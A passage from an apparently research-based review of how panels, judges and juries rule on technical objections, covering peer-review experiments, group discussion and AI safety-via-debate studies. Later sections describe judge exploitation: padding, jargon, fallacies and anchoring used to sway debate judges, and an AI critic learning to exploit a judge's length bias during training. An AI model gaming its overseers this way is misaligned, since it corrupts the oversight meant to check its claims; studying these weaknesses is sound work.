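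On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously. Neither experiment had a set of correct decisions to check the committees against. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting the references would be consistent without being correct.

### Flaws that one committee found

A small part of the 2021 experiment comes closer to ruling on objections. If only one committee recommended a paper, the conference accepted it unless the other had found a "fatal flaw", such as an error in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix. The program chairs made the final decision. They rejected four papers on these grounds, including one that the other committee had picked as a spotlight, a distinction given to only 260 of the 9,122 submissions.

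In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, not whether it was real. They agreed on conditions for accepting the papers, and both eventually got in. Altogether, a possible fatal flaw decided or complicated at most six of the 203 splits.

In a survey after the decisions came out, area chairs and senior area chairs described cases in which one of the two committees reviewing a paper noticed an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or closely related earlier work that the other missed. Beygelzimer and colleagues don't give a count. These cases are mostly evidence about finding errors rather than ruling on criticisms, because the committee that missed the problem never had to rule on it.

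In the survey, the chairs also gave their opinions after they had access to the other committee's reviews and discussion. In 48% of responses, they called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, they said the other committee had been right.

That result is lopsided, because two opposite decisions can't both be right. If chairs could recognize the better decision, and were equally likely to respond whether or not it was theirs, about half of those who took a side should have conceded. They may not have been equally likely to respond, since Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that the chairs who answered may have been the more diligent ones. The researchers also received feedback on only 99 of the 203 papers, with both committees answering for just 18. Many of the disagreements were about merit, where there may be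 no right answer. Still, it would be unwise to rely on a committee to overturn its own ruling when shown an objection it missed, so an appeal should probably go to different people.

### Voting and talking after a debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested panels on questions with known answers. Nonexperts recruited online chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar subject, such as supersonic aircraft or mirror-image molecules, then read a short debate between two AI systems and chose again. Afterwards, the researchers sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted the votes in each group.

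Simple majorities were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Majorities weighted by confidence were right 45.8% of the time before and 65.3% after, the best result of any method the researchers tried with people. Much of the gain in both cases comes from reading the debate. Across the three experiments that supplied the groups, about 59% of individuals were right after reading it. Under the jury theorem, three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the simple majorities achieved. Weighting by confidence added a net two correct groups out of 72.

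Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one of the experiments, groups of two to four people read the debate and then discussed the question for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A few people switched to the right answer, and about as many switched away from it.

Carro and colleagues also ran panels of AI judges, and controlled who was in the minority by instructing each judge to start from either a true or a false belief about the topic. In panels of three copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were alone in being right gave way during discussion 25.8% of the time, while those who were alone in being wrong gave way 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The pattern reversed when the panels mixed models and personas. With seven judges, a wrong minority then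 gave way 27.8% of the time and a right one 11.1%.

The evidence that falsehoods are more persuasive is weak, because the difference in the uniform panels was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the judges' confidence, and the judges were copies of one model playing assigned roles. The evidence of pressure to conform is clearer. In the uniform three-judge panels, judges in the minority changed their answers three times as often as those in the majority. When panels had to reach a consensus, the accuracy of those that began with a majority holding the true belief fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

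### When the truth wins

Psychologists have found that group discussion works much better on a different kind of problem. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) gave Swiss students this puzzle: Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that there isn't enough information.

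Working alone, 22% of the students solved it. After discussion in groups of three to five, 63% had the right answer. In all 11 of the analyzed groups where at least one member had solved it alone, the group adopted that answer, even though in five of them a single person had to persuade everyone else. In four of the 11, the most confident member was someone with the wrong answer. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". (The researchers left out one group that had a correct member but settled on the wrong answer. It had argued that widowers, for example, might be neither married nor unmarried.)

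An earlier experiment in the same paper is closer to adjudication, because people read one written argument against their own answer. Of 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched to the right one. None of the 19 who had understood the puzzle switched to the wrong answer. When the researchers changed the puzzle so that the same argument was no longer valid, only one of 26 people was persuaded by it.

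If truth wins, a panel needs only one member who sees the answer, so its accuracy is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ, where n is the number of members and a is each member's chance of solving the problem. Three people who each have a 40% chance would succeed 78.4% of the time, compared with 35.2% if they decided by majority vote. Solving the problem has to mean understanding it here, because someone who guessed correctly has no argument to offer.

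The two sets of results probably differ because of what the person who is right can show the others. The puzzle's answer can be demonstrated in two lines, using only facts everyone has. In Carro and colleagues' study, a participant who correctly believed that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights could point only to a debate the others had already read, and nobody was allowed to look anything up. Trouche and colleagues borrow an older account in which an answer is demonstrable only if, among other things, the member who is right has enough ability, motivation and time to show the others why.

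An objection that a lemma fails when n = 2 should usually meet these conditions, because one member can work through the case in front of the others. Whether two groups of patients are similar enough to compare is more a matter of judgment, so a panel can expect roughly the accuracy that the jury theorem allows, minus what it loses to shared mistakes and conformity.

Some objections have a demonstration that not every panel member can follow. In an older experiment that Trouche and colleagues discuss, children did worse after talking about a physics problem that required the concept of angular speed, which they hadn't learned. A confident member with a wrong answer can also win over the group when the mathematics is easy. When ten-year-olds discussed a problem about a stamp collector's repeated trades, the right answer prevailed in only 8 of the 13 groups where someone had found it, compared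 with 14 of 15 for two other problems. A panel ruling on a technical objection therefore needs more than one member who can follow the argument.

### Discussion in grant and conference panels

Grant reviewers mostly like panel discussions. Those surveyed by Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues (2020) in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* said that the discussions clarified differences of opinion, although some complained of an uneven focus and limited participation by reviewers who hadn't been assigned the proposal. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European Union research grants, cites earlier studies in which discussion reduced disagreement within a panel without making the final score more reliable. The European reviewers already agreed closely before they met, so their discussions could not have helped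 much.

More reviewers do seem to help. *What makes an effective grants peer reviewer?* cites a study in which larger panels were more reliable, and simple averaging would predict this. If two reviewers' scores have a correlation of r, and their errors are independent, the averages of two separate panels of k reviewers should have a correlation of

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Several of the studies covered in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* found that the reliability of a single reviewer's rating was around 0.2, though others found much higher values. At 0.2, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.43 for the average rating of a panel of three and 0.71 for a panel of ten.

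In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two committees reviewed the same papers. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when the first reviews came out and 0.586 after authors had replied and reviewers had discussed the papers. The replies and discussion barely increased agreement between the committees. Some authors had put most of their effort into answering the committee that seemed more favorable, which may have hidden a small improvement.

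The 2014 scores suggest something similar. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that reviewers share half the variation in scores, which implies a correlation of 0.5 between two reviewers. If reviews were independent, the two committees' averages of three reviews should have had a correlation of about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. Discussion may have moved reviewers closer to others on their own committee but not to the other committee. If area chairs picked like-minded reviewers, that would have produced the same gap.

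In the model in Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2022), discussion usually makes majorities more accurate because members pool what they know. It fails to do so only when it leads the group to give widely shared evidence too much weight. Suppose one panel member knows that two hospitals used different tests, and another has noticed that all the treated patients came from one of them. Together, these facts may show that an objection is valid, even though neither would do so alone. Members with the same training who have read only the objection and the reply have little information of this kind to share. Choosing members from different fields would give them more to share, but it could also increase disagreement. In the *ReviewScore* study, annotators whose research was furthest from the papers accounted for much of the disagreement.

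## Nonexperts who hear both sides

In many technical disputes, only a few people can follow the argument, and anyone else adds little to a panel. Another option is to let a nonexpert rule after hearing both sides. Someone who couldn't have found the error in a proof may still recognize it once an opponent has pointed it out and the author has failed to explain it away. Irving and colleagues based their case for debate on a stronger hope, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater who defends a wrong answer will eventually have to make a claim that the other side can refute in front of the judge.

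### How debate and consultancy work

Most experiments with human judges use some version of the procedure developed in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The judge gets a difficult question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, one right and one wrong, but can't read the story. Two debaters who can read it must each defend one of the answers.

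1. The judge reads the question and states a probability for each answer.
2. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's. A statement can run to 750 characters, and up to 250 of them can be quotations from the story. The software highlights these so that the judge knows they are genuine.
3. The judge asks questions or comments, updates the probabilities, and either stops or pays a small penalty for another round.
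4. If the debate continues, the debaters reply in turn. The judge sees neither reply until both are in, because dishonest debaters often take longer to write.

The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the final probability on the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who says 50–50 at the start and stops scores −1. Before the penalty, a judge who puts 90% on the right answer scores about −0.15, and one who puts 90% on the wrong answer scores about −3.3, so judges who claim more confidence than they have risk a much lower score. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the judge's final probability on that debater's answer, whether it is right or wrong.

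Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert, the consultant, who has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. The judge knows this and can ask questions, but nobody contradicts the consultant. The consultant can write and quote twice as much per round as a debater, so the total amount of text is the same in both.

An editor who hears only from the critic is in roughly the position of a judge in consultancy, and one who also hears from the author is closer to a judge in a debate. The results also translate into the measures used for rulings on objections. If half of the claims before a judge are right, the judge's accuracy, a, is the average of s and 1 − f, so discrimination is

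J = 2a − 1

A judge who is right 75% of the time therefore has a J of 0.5. This conversion is approximate, because choosing between two answers isn't quite the same as ruling on whether one answer contains an error.

### Short debates about a text the judge could read

The earliest of these experiments, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), found no benefit from hearing both sides. The researchers paid 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Each argument came with one to three quotations. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds with the story, enough time to search it but not to read it. They saw either the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments.

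Judges were most accurate when they had only the quotations. Those who said they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who hadn't, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. The writers had argued independently, though, so none had pointed out the flaws in another's case.

The same group added rebuttals in a follow-up experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They hired ten professional writers to attack the earlier arguments. They also hired better judges, keeping the top 16 of 32 from a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges could abstain, which made sense if they were less than 60% sure under one set of payoffs, or less than 75% sure under the other. The table gives their final judgments.

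| Payoffs and material | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if 60% sure: story and quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Answer if 60% sure: arguments and rebuttals too | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Answer if 75% sure: story and quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Answer if 75% sure: arguments and rebuttals too | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

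Judges were slightly less accurate with arguments than without them under the looser payoffs, and equally accurate under the stricter ones. Neither result was statistically significant. The judges already had the story and the relevant quotations, and were right about four times in five without help. Reading the arguments also took time they could have used to read the story. These seem more likely reasons for the lack of improvement than bad writing, since the researchers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average and rated those for the right answer higher.

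### Judges who saw only what the debaters quoted

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story. Their 19 participants, mostly undergraduates from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, which gives a J of 0.68 for debate and 0.48 for consultancy. Some of the questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer, so the researchers estimated that the best achievable accuracy was about 92.5%.

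Nearly all of the difference comes from how judges treated wrong answers. Dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. Overall accuracy with consultants was 74%, so judges must have accepted honest consultants' answers about 88% of the time. In debates, the right answer won 84% of the time and the wrong one 16%. Adding an opponent barely changed how often judges accepted a right answer, but it more than halved how often they accepted a wrong one. If the same is true of technical disputes, hearing the author's reply helps mainly by protecting sound work from spurious objections.

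Judges in debates did better than judges in consultancies even though they saw less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8%. Who chose the quotations mattered more than how much the judges read. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get the key passage from a dishonest consultant, which an opponent in a debate would have quoted.

The mistakes in debates had more varied causes. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument, and in 25%, the judge stopped after the opening statements, before either side could answer the other. These percentages are rough because there were only about 24 mistakes, and they total more than 100% because some mistakes had several causes. An editor who rules on an objection and a reply without letting the critic respond also stops early.

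There are reasons to be careful with the ten-point difference, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers had collected debates for months before introducing consultancy, and the participants changed in the meantime. The judges were also unusually good at following arguments. Even so, they were overconfident. When at least 95% sure after a debate, they were right 88% of the time. In consultancy, the average judge scored worse than they would have by saying 50–50 at the start and stopping.

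*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a similar difference with AI debaters and less specialized judges. The researchers trained 30 recruits as judges and kept 21. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which drafted 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one a model rated most persuasive. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

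Michael and colleagues had also tried GPT-4 as a debater and found no advantage for debate over consultancy, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. The AI debaters used only about a quarter of the space they had for quotations, and 35% of what they quoted was repetition. The AI consultants were also unconvincing when they defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when the consultant defended the right answer. Because the AI argued so poorly, the experiment was not much of a test of either procedure.

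Khan and colleagues also let some judges question the debaters after each round, but this made them no more accurate than judges who only read a finished transcript. That is encouraging for journals, where the adjudicator usually reads a written exchange. Judges also knew fairly well when they were likely to be wrong. For finished transcripts, when the researchers kept only the rulings in which the judge was at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%.

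### Judges who already had an opinion

An adjudicator in a technical dispute often already has a view, at least about the kind of work in question, whereas few people have views on the plot of an obscure science-fiction story before a debate about it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges with strong opinions by asking them whether particular claims about COVID-19 were true. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 skeptics, who took part in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The AI debaters and consultants had relevant scientific sources and cited them.

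In this experiment, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate improved skeptics' accuracy by 7 points and that of people with mainstream views by about the same amount. With consultancy, skeptics improved by 5 points, but the accuracy of people with mainstream views fell from 63.4% to 55.9%.

In 223 of the consultancies, the consultant argued against the judge's initial answer, much like a dispute in which only the critic speaks. Judges changed their minds 75% of the time when the consultant was right, but they also gave up a correct answer 51% of the time when the consultant was wrong. Treating the consultant's case as an objection to the judge's initial answer gives s = 0.75, f = 0.51 and a J of only 0.24.

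Debate mainly reduced how often judges were talked out of a right answer. Rahman and colleagues split the judges into three groups by their initial confidence. Depending on the group, judges who started with the right answer abandoned it in 12% to 20% of debates, compared with 27% to 41% of consultancies. Judges who started with the wrong answer corrected it in 33% to 62% of debates and 42% to 54% of consultancies, but these differences between the procedures were not significant. As in Michael and colleagues' experiment, an opponent did a lot to stop judges from accepting false claims but little to help them accept correct ones.

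In the single-judge experiments by Carro and colleagues, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of up to 100 words each. They argued from what the model already knew, and nobody had a hidden text or a file of sources. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while in a separate consultancy group it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group started well below 50%, so tossing a coin for the second answer would have produced almost 9 points of the 16-point rise. The percentages imply that the group had only about 92 people, too few for its final 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. The researchers also combined this group with participants from another experiment who read a debate before discussing it in groups. Of this larger sample, 61.3% were right after reading the debate, which is clearly better than chance but gives a J of only 0.23.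 Among those in the sample who were at least 75% confident, 74% were right.

To check whether people had learned something about the topic or had only picked a winner, Carro and colleagues had another group read a debate on one claim and then answer a question about a related one. For example, people might read about US policy on supersonic aircraft and then answer a question about a crash in 2000. Accuracy on the related claim was 58.4%, about the same as on the debated claim and again not significantly better than chance.

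### Hidden evidence

The usual explanation for these mixed results is that debate helps mainly when debaters can quote evidence that the judge can't see. On this view, debate is a good way to show someone the important parts of a long document they haven't read, but it is much less useful to someone who already has the document.

| Experiment | What the judge couldn't see | Without debaters | Consultancy | Debate |
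|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Nothing, but time was short | 81% | – | 78% |
| Michael and colleagues | The story | – | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | The debaters' sources | 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Nothing | 41% | 49% | 58% |

(The figures without debaters for the last two experiments are the debate group's answers before the debate. The figures for Parrish and colleagues leave out abstentions and come from the looser payoffs.)

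Much of the table fits this explanation. Debate added 28 points for Khan and colleagues' judges, who started with only the question, and none for Parrish and colleagues' judges, who had the story. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, because without it a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge couldn't tell. Experiments with AI judges also fit the explanation. According to the review of earlier work in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate with no hidden information was not significantly better than asking a weak AI judge the question directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller in mathematics, coding and logic than in the hidden-text experiments.

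But the comparison with consultancy doesn't fit so well for human judges. Debate beat consultancy by 9 or 10 points in all four experiments that included both, although only two of them hid a text from the judges. The 9 points in Carro and colleagues' experiment could easily be chance. Rahman and colleagues' result is more solid, though their debaters had sources that the judges lacked. Four experiments are too few to be sure, but they suggest that debate helps in two ways. It gives judges evidence, which matters only if they don't already have it. It also ensures that a one-sided case is answered, which may matter even when judges can see all the evidence.

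In a technical dispute, asking the author to reply is probably well worth the effort if the adjudicator would otherwise rule on the critic's letter alone. It is much less clear that hearing the two sides argue would help an adjudicator who would otherwise study the disputed passage directly.

Whether hearing both sides helps also depends on why the adjudicator can't settle the matter alone. In a dispute over a proof, the adjudicator can usually see the whole proof but can't follow it. None of these experiments tested that situation. Parrish and colleagues' judges could see everything but were short of time, and Michael and colleagues say their study didn't address gaps in reasoning skill. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an argument that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. If the critic says that n = 2 is a counterexample and the author says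 that the lemma excludes it, someone who can't read the lemma's conditions can judge only by how confident each side sounds. And if the argument is long enough, even the opponent may be unable to find its flaw.

Empirical papers are different because their authors often hold data, code and laboratory records that the adjudicator hasn't seen. Rosendaal complained that the hydroxychloroquine paper gave almost no information about its patients. A reply that included the patients' records would have given the society's committee new evidence on whether the groups were comparable, much as a quotation from the story does in the experiments. In a journal dispute, though, someone would have to check the records, whereas software had checked the quotations.

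### Judges and lawyers

Courts have long asked nonexperts to rule on science after hearing both sides. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for deciding whether scientific testimony is reliable enough for a jury to hear. It suggested that they consider whether some observation could show the theory to be wrong, whether scientists in the field generally accept it, whether the research has been peer reviewed, and how often the method gives wrong results. The justices expected cross-examination and opposing experts to expose any bad science that judges admitted.

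Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed a representative sample of 400 state court judges. Only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates. The survey didn't measure how well the judges would rule, and someone who can't explain falsifiability might still see that a study needed a control group.

Experiments suggest that many judges don't notice flaws in scientific evidence. Margaret Kovera, a psychologist who has studied this question for three decades, reviews the research in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. In one experiment, Kovera and McAuliff gave judges a description of a study that an expert planned to present in a sexual harassment case. Some judges read about a sound study. Others read about one that lacked a control group, contained a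 confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or let the experimenters' expectations influence the outcome. The quality of the study had no effect on whether judges admitted the testimony. In a later experiment, judges were about as willing to admit testimony based on an unreliable intelligence test as on a reliable one.

These judges had to notice the flaws unaided, but in a real trial they would expect the opposing lawyer to object. Kovera and colleagues therefore gave the same materials to attorneys. Nearly all (95%) said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, and the quality of the study made no difference. When they described how they would cross-examine the expert, they rarely mentioned flaws in the study's design, and they questioned the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. The fact that attorneys like these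 object doesn't show whether a study is sound, so the judge has to work that out from the content of the objection.

### What jurors notice, and what they notice once someone explains it

Jurors seem somewhat better at spotting a missing control group than at spotting subtler problems, although the findings conflict. In several experiments that Kovera reviews, jurors missed all the flaws that judges and attorneys had missed. *I Spy with My Little Eye (2010)* tested 223 people eligible for jury service. They rated a sound study above a version with no control group, but not above versions with a confound or experimenter bias. A research summary quoted in Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* describes the same pattern.

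By this standard, Rosendaal's objection to the hydroxychloroquine paper was hard to judge, because the paper did have a control group and the problem was confounding.

The same summary reports that mock jurors were less critical of a study when they encountered it in a trial than when they read it outside one, perhaps because they assumed that a judge had already checked it. If so, both stages of review fail together, because judges admit flawed studies expecting jurors to hear them challenged, and jurors trust the studies because judges admitted them. Something similar could happen when an editor treats publication in a good journal as a reason to doubt a later critic.

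In the experiments that Kovera reviews, a scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors recognize that a study lacked a control group. It didn't help them recognize that a study had failed to measure what it claimed to measure, or that a psychological test gave unreliable results. This may be because a lawyer can explain in a sentence or two why a study needs a control group, while the other two problems require some background in statistics or measurement to understand.

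Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, ran a mock trial in which one expert's evidence was known to be better. A worker claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused his cancer. One side's expert described a sound study in rats, and the other side's expert described a study that had no control group, gave the rats unrealistic doses and had not been peer reviewed. The researchers varied which side had the sound study and which actor voiced each expert, so that students could not use the side or the voice to tell which study was better. All 192 students heard lawyers attack both experts over their credentials and fees. Half of them also heard a lawyer name the flaws in the weaker study.

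Hearing about the flaws had little effect on how credible students found the two experts until they discussed the case in groups of six. Before discussion, students who had heard about the flaws rated both the stronger and the weaker expert at about 4.5 on a six-point scale. Afterward, they rated the stronger expert 5.1 and the weaker one 3.5. Among students who had heard only about credentials and fees, the ratings after discussion were 4.8 and 4.4. Discussion did not improve accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment. It may have helped here because these students had a specific, checkable point to pass on to each other, as did the students who had solved the marriage puzzle.

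The effect on verdicts was smaller. Salerno and colleagues combined each student's verdict and confidence into a score from 1 to 22, where 22 meant complete confidence in the verdict that the better study supported. After discussion, the average was 17.5 for students who had heard the flaws named and 16.5 for those who hadn't. Only 13 of the 32 juries unanimously reached the right verdict within half an hour. Unanimity is a demanding standard, but real juries have to meet it too.

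Opposing experts, the other safeguard the Supreme Court had in mind, have mostly failed to help jurors judge research more accurately. In the experiments Kovera reviews, hearing a second expert criticize the first made jurors doubt both, whether or not the criticized research was sound. This amounts to upholding more valid objections and more spurious ones, without getting better at telling them apart. The exception was an experiment in which the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to take jurors through each flaw and explain how it undermined the other expert's conclusions.

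## Length, order, jargon and prior belief

A juror who sometimes misreads a chart will make mistakes that neither side can exploit. But if the juror tends to believe whichever expert talks longer, both sides have a reason to talk longer, including the side that is wrong. Adding jurors with the same bias doesn't help, because the bias pushes every vote the same way.

Judge exploitation means winning rulings through a judge's predictable errors instead of by being right. A critic can do this without understanding the errors, by trying different styles and keeping whatever wins. An AI critic can learn to exploit a judge's preference for length in roughly this way during training.

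### Padding a review

Goldberg and colleagues tested the effect of review length at NeurIPS 2022. They took one review of each of ten papers and wrote a longer version with no added content. To do this, they repeated the form's headings as sentences, restated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions. The originals averaged 268 words and the padded versions 755. The 458 evaluators had reviewed other papers for the conference, knew the general area and had not seen the original reviews. Each rated one version, chosen at random, on a scale from 1 to 7.

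The reviews padded with text that added no content averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73, a difference of 0.56 points. Goldberg and colleagues also fitted a model that separates a review's quality from its scorers' habits. Based on the model's estimate of how much reviews differ in quality, an extra 0.56 points would lift an average review above about three-quarters of the others. Padding raised scores for coverage the most (0.83 on a five-point scale) and scores for understanding of the paper the least (0.25). The overall gain was smaller among the 124 senior reviewers (0.39) than among the rest (0.58).

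These evaluators were scoring whole reviews, so the result doesn't show that padding makes anyone more likely to uphold a particular objection. Length may sway people less when they are deciding whether a lemma fails for n = 2 than when they are deciding whether a review is thorough. The result matters more for schemes that reward critics for the overall quality of their reviews, because padding is an easy way to raise that score.

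Authors had a much stronger bias, against reviews that recommended rejecting their papers. Goldberg and colleagues compared 418 pairs of reviews. In each pair, the same author had rated two reviews of their paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews were similar in length and had received similar scores from people other than the authors, but authors scored the reviews recommending rejection 1.4 points lower. Other evaluators showed no strong trend of this kind. An author's low opinion of a critical review is therefore weak evidence against it, although the author may still be best able to explain why an objection fails.

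In the same study, two people who had scored the same two reviews disagreed about which was better in 28% to 32% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The 28% to 32% excludes ties, which made up 29% of cases for overall quality and more for the individual criteria.

### Four ways to tilt a debate

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested whether style can change a ruling when the judge also hears the other side. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI system accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers of the original story had thought them guilty. Each side gave an opening account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The 369 judges, recruited online, each read one debate but not the story itself, and earned a small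 bonus for choosing the right side.

For each story, the researchers wrote one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side used a manipulative style, giving 68 debates in all. The four styles were:

- **Anchoring:** building the later arguments around the facts the side had presented in its opening.
- **Verbosity:** using more words and adding an extra supporting reason.
- **Fallacies:** relying on a logical fallacy, such as a false choice between two options.
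- **Jargon:** using legal or forensic language that added nothing to the argument.

Each style appeared equally often on the true side and the false side, so Liu and colleagues could separate its effect from the effect of being right.

Overall, the manipulations moved rulings 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The separate estimates were 7.1 points for fallacies, 7.2 for jargon, 9.2 for anchoring and 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant alone, and the differences between them could easily be chance. This is decent evidence that the manipulations worked as a group, but it doesn't show which of them worked.

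Judges chose the first speaker 67% of the time when the first speaker used the manipulative style and 50% when the second speaker did, and the 8.6 points are half of that gap. In the plain debates, they chose the first speaker 71% of the time. Compared with those debates, the manipulations raised the second speaker's share by about 21 points and didn't help the first speaker at all. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so this difference between the speakers may be due to chance, but it makes the average effect less certain.

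The effect is probably larger than it would be in an ordinary dispute because of how the researchers built the debates. They tested each manipulated debate on six AI models, kept it only if at least one model switched toward the manipulated side and none switched away, and rewrote it otherwise. The result is therefore an estimate of what a debater could gain by testing arguments on AI judges first, which a critic with access to AI models could also do. The opponent's text also stayed the same in every version, so nobody pointed out the fallacies or explained the jargon, as a live opponent might have.

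These judges were also easy to sway because they had little idea who was guilty. They were right about 52% of the time overall, which gives a discrimination (J) of only about 0.03. Detective stories differ from technical work, where an expert with a proof to check has firmer evidence than a suspect's clothes.

Suppose, though, that a similar shift applied to an adjudicator who upholds 80% of valid objections and 20% of spurious ones. If every critic used the manipulative style, both rates would rise by 8.6 points and J would stay at 0.6. If only critics with spurious objections used it, J would fall to about 0.51. Out of 100 objections, 20 of them valid, the adjudicator would then uphold 16 valid objections and about 23 spurious ones, instead of 16 of each.

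### Who speaks first

Judges in the detective-story experiment were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two. The culprit may have been easier to identify in the two stories where the true side spoke first.

The AI models' rulings are a small reason to doubt that explanation. On the plain debates, the models were right in 5 of 12 rulings on the stories where the true side spoke first and 8 of 12 on the others. But the models may have their own bias toward one speaking position, and 24 rulings are very few. Running each debate in both orders would settle the question.

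An experiment with researchers as reviewers found no sign that first impressions persist. Computer scientists often complain that reviewers ignore authors' replies, and at one conference, ACL 2018, only 13% of scores changed after authors replied. *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens because reviewers stick too closely to their first scores. In the experiment, 108 people who had or were studying for a PhD reviewed a fake paper. One group saw an animated graph of the paper's results. The other saw a frozen frame in which the method barely improved on the baseline. After submitting their reviews, this second group learned that the animation had failed to play, and could then watch it and change their scores.

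Reviewers who first saw a frozen frame instead of the animation gave the paper's evaluation lower scores, as intended. After they watched the animation, their scores were no lower than those of the group that had seen it from the start. With 108 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect. It was also an easy case for changing one's mind, because the new evidence was plain to see and a technical fault had caused the mistake, whereas a reviewer who accepts an author's reply usually has to admit being wrong. Still, the result suggests that experts can abandon a first impression when the correction is clear, and that some of the replies that change nothing are unconvincing.

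### Confident judges

Judges' confidence did not predict their accuracy in the detective-story experiment. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues asked judges to rate their confidence from 1 to 7, and the 107 who answered 6 or 7 were right less than half the time. More confident judges were also slightly more likely to side with a manipulative debater, though the trend was barely statistically significant.

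Judges' confidence was a much better guide to their accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates about hidden texts than in the detective-story debates. The difference probably has several causes. The hidden-text debaters could quote verified passages, and their judges were trained and ruled on many debates. The detective-story judges ruled on one debate after a short practice round and faced no penalty for overstating their confidence. An editor who rules on a technical dispute once a year, and never finds out who was right, has little chance to learn when to trust their own certainty.

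Experts can also be far too confident that their colleagues would agree with them. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) asked referees to predict how well their ratings of a paper's methods would match those of other referees, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They predicted 0.69 on average, but the actual figure was 0.03.

### When reviewers dislike the result

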